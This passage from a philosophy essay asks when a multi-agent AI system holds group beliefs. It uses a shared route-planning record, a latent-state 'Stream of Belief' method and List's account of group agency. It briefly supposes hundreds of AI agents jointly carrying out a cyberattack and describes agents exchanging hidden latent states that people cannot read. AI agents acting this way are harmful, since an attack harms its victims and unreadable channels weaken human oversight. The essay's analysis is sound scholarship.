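If only running instances are members, correlativism implies that the system doesn't believe the entry, because the instance that wrote it no longer exists. A board likewise doesn't keep a belief just because a former director held it. A summativist might say that the new instances believe the entry because they can look it up. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with a failing memory can have beliefs stored in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. But he wrote the entries himself, whereas the new instances have never seen theirs. Being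 able to look something up also can't be enough for belief, since a librarian doesn't believe everything in her library. The summativist could count only entries that an instance would find and rely on whenever they mattered. But that is a functionalist test, and all six instances would use the same entry in the same way. It therefore seems simpler to ascribe one belief to the system than six to its members.

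The joint-acceptance account applies more easily here than to Google's record of Nagel's dinner. Google's employees couldn't uphold a claim that privacy rules kept them from seeing, but these instances can look up the entry. They could agree to let whatever is in the record stand as the system's view. But new instances keep starting after any such agreement. A developer may instruct each one to treat the record as authoritative, but receiving an instruction isn't the same as expressing readiness. Each new instance would have to accept the record openly, as Bob accepts Alice's rules, and be capable of making a commitment.

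A functionalist can't answer from the entry alone, and would need to know what the system does with it.

The first question is whether the software would retrieve the entry when it is relevant. Suppose an order arrives for a customer on the far side of the bridge. If the software searches the record for entries worded like the order, and the order gives only the customer's address, it may miss the entry about Mill Road. An entry that the software almost never finds when it is needed is stored but effectively unavailable. But if the software would find it whenever a planned route crossed the bridge, it makes no difference that no instance has it in its context now, since people also have many beliefs they aren't thinking about.

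The entry must also change with the evidence. If the bridge reopens early and an instance reads about it, the system should stop treating the bridge as closed. If the instance adds "Mill Road bridge open" but leaves the old entry in place, later instances may find either one. The lorries' routes will then depend on which entry is found, so the system has no settled belief. Dating the entries and having instances always go by the latest can avoid this.

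An entry can be false and still be a belief. In one of Wang and colleagues' failure examples, Alice tells Bob that she will continue exploring an office and take things to the bed. From this, the system wrongly records that Bob believes that Alice believes the bed is in the office. For a functionalist, whether this entry is a belief depends on whether later evidence would correct it.

Finally, the entry has to guide what the system does. If the system believes the bridge is closed, we would expect instances to send lorries another way and allow more time for the journey. Wang and colleagues report a case where this kind of guidance failed. Alice noted that she had last seen Bob in an unexplored office, then searched that office even though he was already there. A single lapse like this is compatible with belief, since people sometimes forget what they know. But if instances regularly found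 the entry about the bridge and sent lorries over it anyway, the system wouldn't believe that the bridge was closed.

Researchers could test this directly by changing "closed" to "open" in the entry, leaving everything else alone, and having the system plan the same deliveries many times with each version. Repetition matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the routes change with the entry, the entry is affecting them. If the lorries avoid the bridge in both versions, there must be another reason, perhaps a shorter road. This test would be very hard to run on a company of people, because they would remember the original entry.

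An interpretationist will usually agree with the functionalist. She can say that the system believes the bridge is closed if this helps us predict that the lorries will avoid it, even if she doesn't know where the information is stored. Neither view requires anyone to feel that the bridge is closed. Searle would deny that the entry is a belief, for the same reason as with Acme's sales forecast.

### A stable state without agreement

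Agents can also share information that people can't read. In Yao, Dong and Du's system, Stream of Belief, four copies of a model exchange what they call "latent beliefs". Instead of adding a single token to an agent's input at each step, the software adds a mixture of the likely tokens:

z = Σ p(v) E[v]

In this formula, p(v) is the probability of token v, and E[v] is the list of numbers that represents v inside the model. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the mixture is 0.7 E[yes] + 0.3 E[no]. An agent's "belief" is a block of 384 such mixtures.

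The agents have slightly different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to check each step. In every cycle, each agent rewrites its block after reading everyone's blocks, and then rewrites it again after reading only its own. If Z is the list of all four blocks and Φ is one complete cycle, the group reaches a "collective equilibrium" Z* when another cycle would change nothing:

Z* = Φ(Z*)

The agents don't have to agree when their blocks stop changing noticeably. In the network example, this happened in the sixth cycle, while one agent still answered "no". The system's answer is the one most agents give when they turn their blocks into text.

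With Qwen3-8B, one of the models Yao and colleagues tested, this method was more accurate on all eight sets of questions than six rival methods that also reason partly or wholly in such hidden states. It beat agents debating in ordinary text on only one set and equalled them on another. The method is therefore useful, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether Z* is a belief of the group.

If the agents' answers express beliefs, a summativist could say that the group in the network example believes "yes", because three of its four members do. She would say the same if their blocks were still changing, so her verdict doesn't depend on the equilibrium. On the joint-acceptance account, there is no group belief. The agents are instructed to reconsider their conclusions, but none of them proposes an answer for the group to uphold, and the agent that answers "no" never agrees to let "yes" stand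 as the group's answer.

For a functionalist, the equilibrium Z* resembles a belief in being stable, since it stays the same when agents go over the same evidence again. But a belief should also respond to new evidence, so Z* would look more like one if showing one agent a missing link changed the group's answer in the right way. A functionalist would have better grounds still for ascribing a belief to the system if it used its answer to repair the network, but it only gives the answer and stops. An interpretationist could predict the answer by supposing that the group believes "yes", but she could predict it just as well by counting the agents' answers.

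The system often answers before it reaches equilibrium. In normal use, it stops once the majority's answer has stayed the same for two cycles. In the network example, the agents' answers stopped changing after the third cycle, but their blocks kept moving until the sixth. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a steady answer doesn't guarantee that the system has settled or that the solution is correct.

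### Systems of agents as group agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems, like companies, meet his conditions for being an agent. He suggests that we can think of a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A system of AI agents is organised like a company, but its members are electronic. List also holds that a group can be an agent even if its members disagree, so the route-planning system could be an agent even though its instances disagree about the bridge.

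The shared record also causes a problem for List and Pettit's view that the members' attitudes, together with the group's procedure, determine the group's attitudes. Two systems could have identical instances with identical opinions and differ only in what their records contain about the bridge. If both retrieve entries reliably, they will send their lorries different ways, and a functionalist will ascribe different beliefs to them. List could treat the record as part of the procedure, but an entry about a bridge is information about the world, not a rule for combining opinions. The same problem arises for a company whose files contain something that no current employee has read.

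List also asks who is responsible when such systems cause harm. Suppose the record wrongly shows a weak bridge as safe, and a lorry damages the bridge. On his view, people share responsibility to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed the system. If they were all careful, their responsibility may add up to less than we would assign to a person who had made the same decision. List tentatively concludes that some AI systems might themselves be responsible, if they could reason about right and wrong. The programme for a July workshop, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group that includes both people and AI can be blameworthy.

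*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test of when several agents form one. It ascribes agency to a group when we can predict what the group does by treating it as rational and goal-directed. This is close to interpretationism, whereas List thinks such predictions are only evidence of agency. The test allows a group to have a goal that none of its members has. In one common kind of learning program, one part predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another chooses actions to raise that prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the whole program acts as if it does.

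Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, their errors were 89 per cent smaller when countries adopted the median vote and 9 per cent larger when a random citizen decided for each country. How a group combines its members' preferences can therefore affect whether it behaves like one agent. The simulation concerns goals, and a similar test for belief would have to vary what the group has been told, for example by editing its shared record.

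Agents can also act together without forming a group agent, as in List's examples of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project. Suppose several hundred AI agents that exchange messages all take part in the same cyberattack. This doesn't show that they share a belief, since some may have their own reasons for joining and others may be copying what they see. The evidence for a group belief would be stronger if the agents relied on the same claim in their messages, and if correcting that claim would change what they did together.
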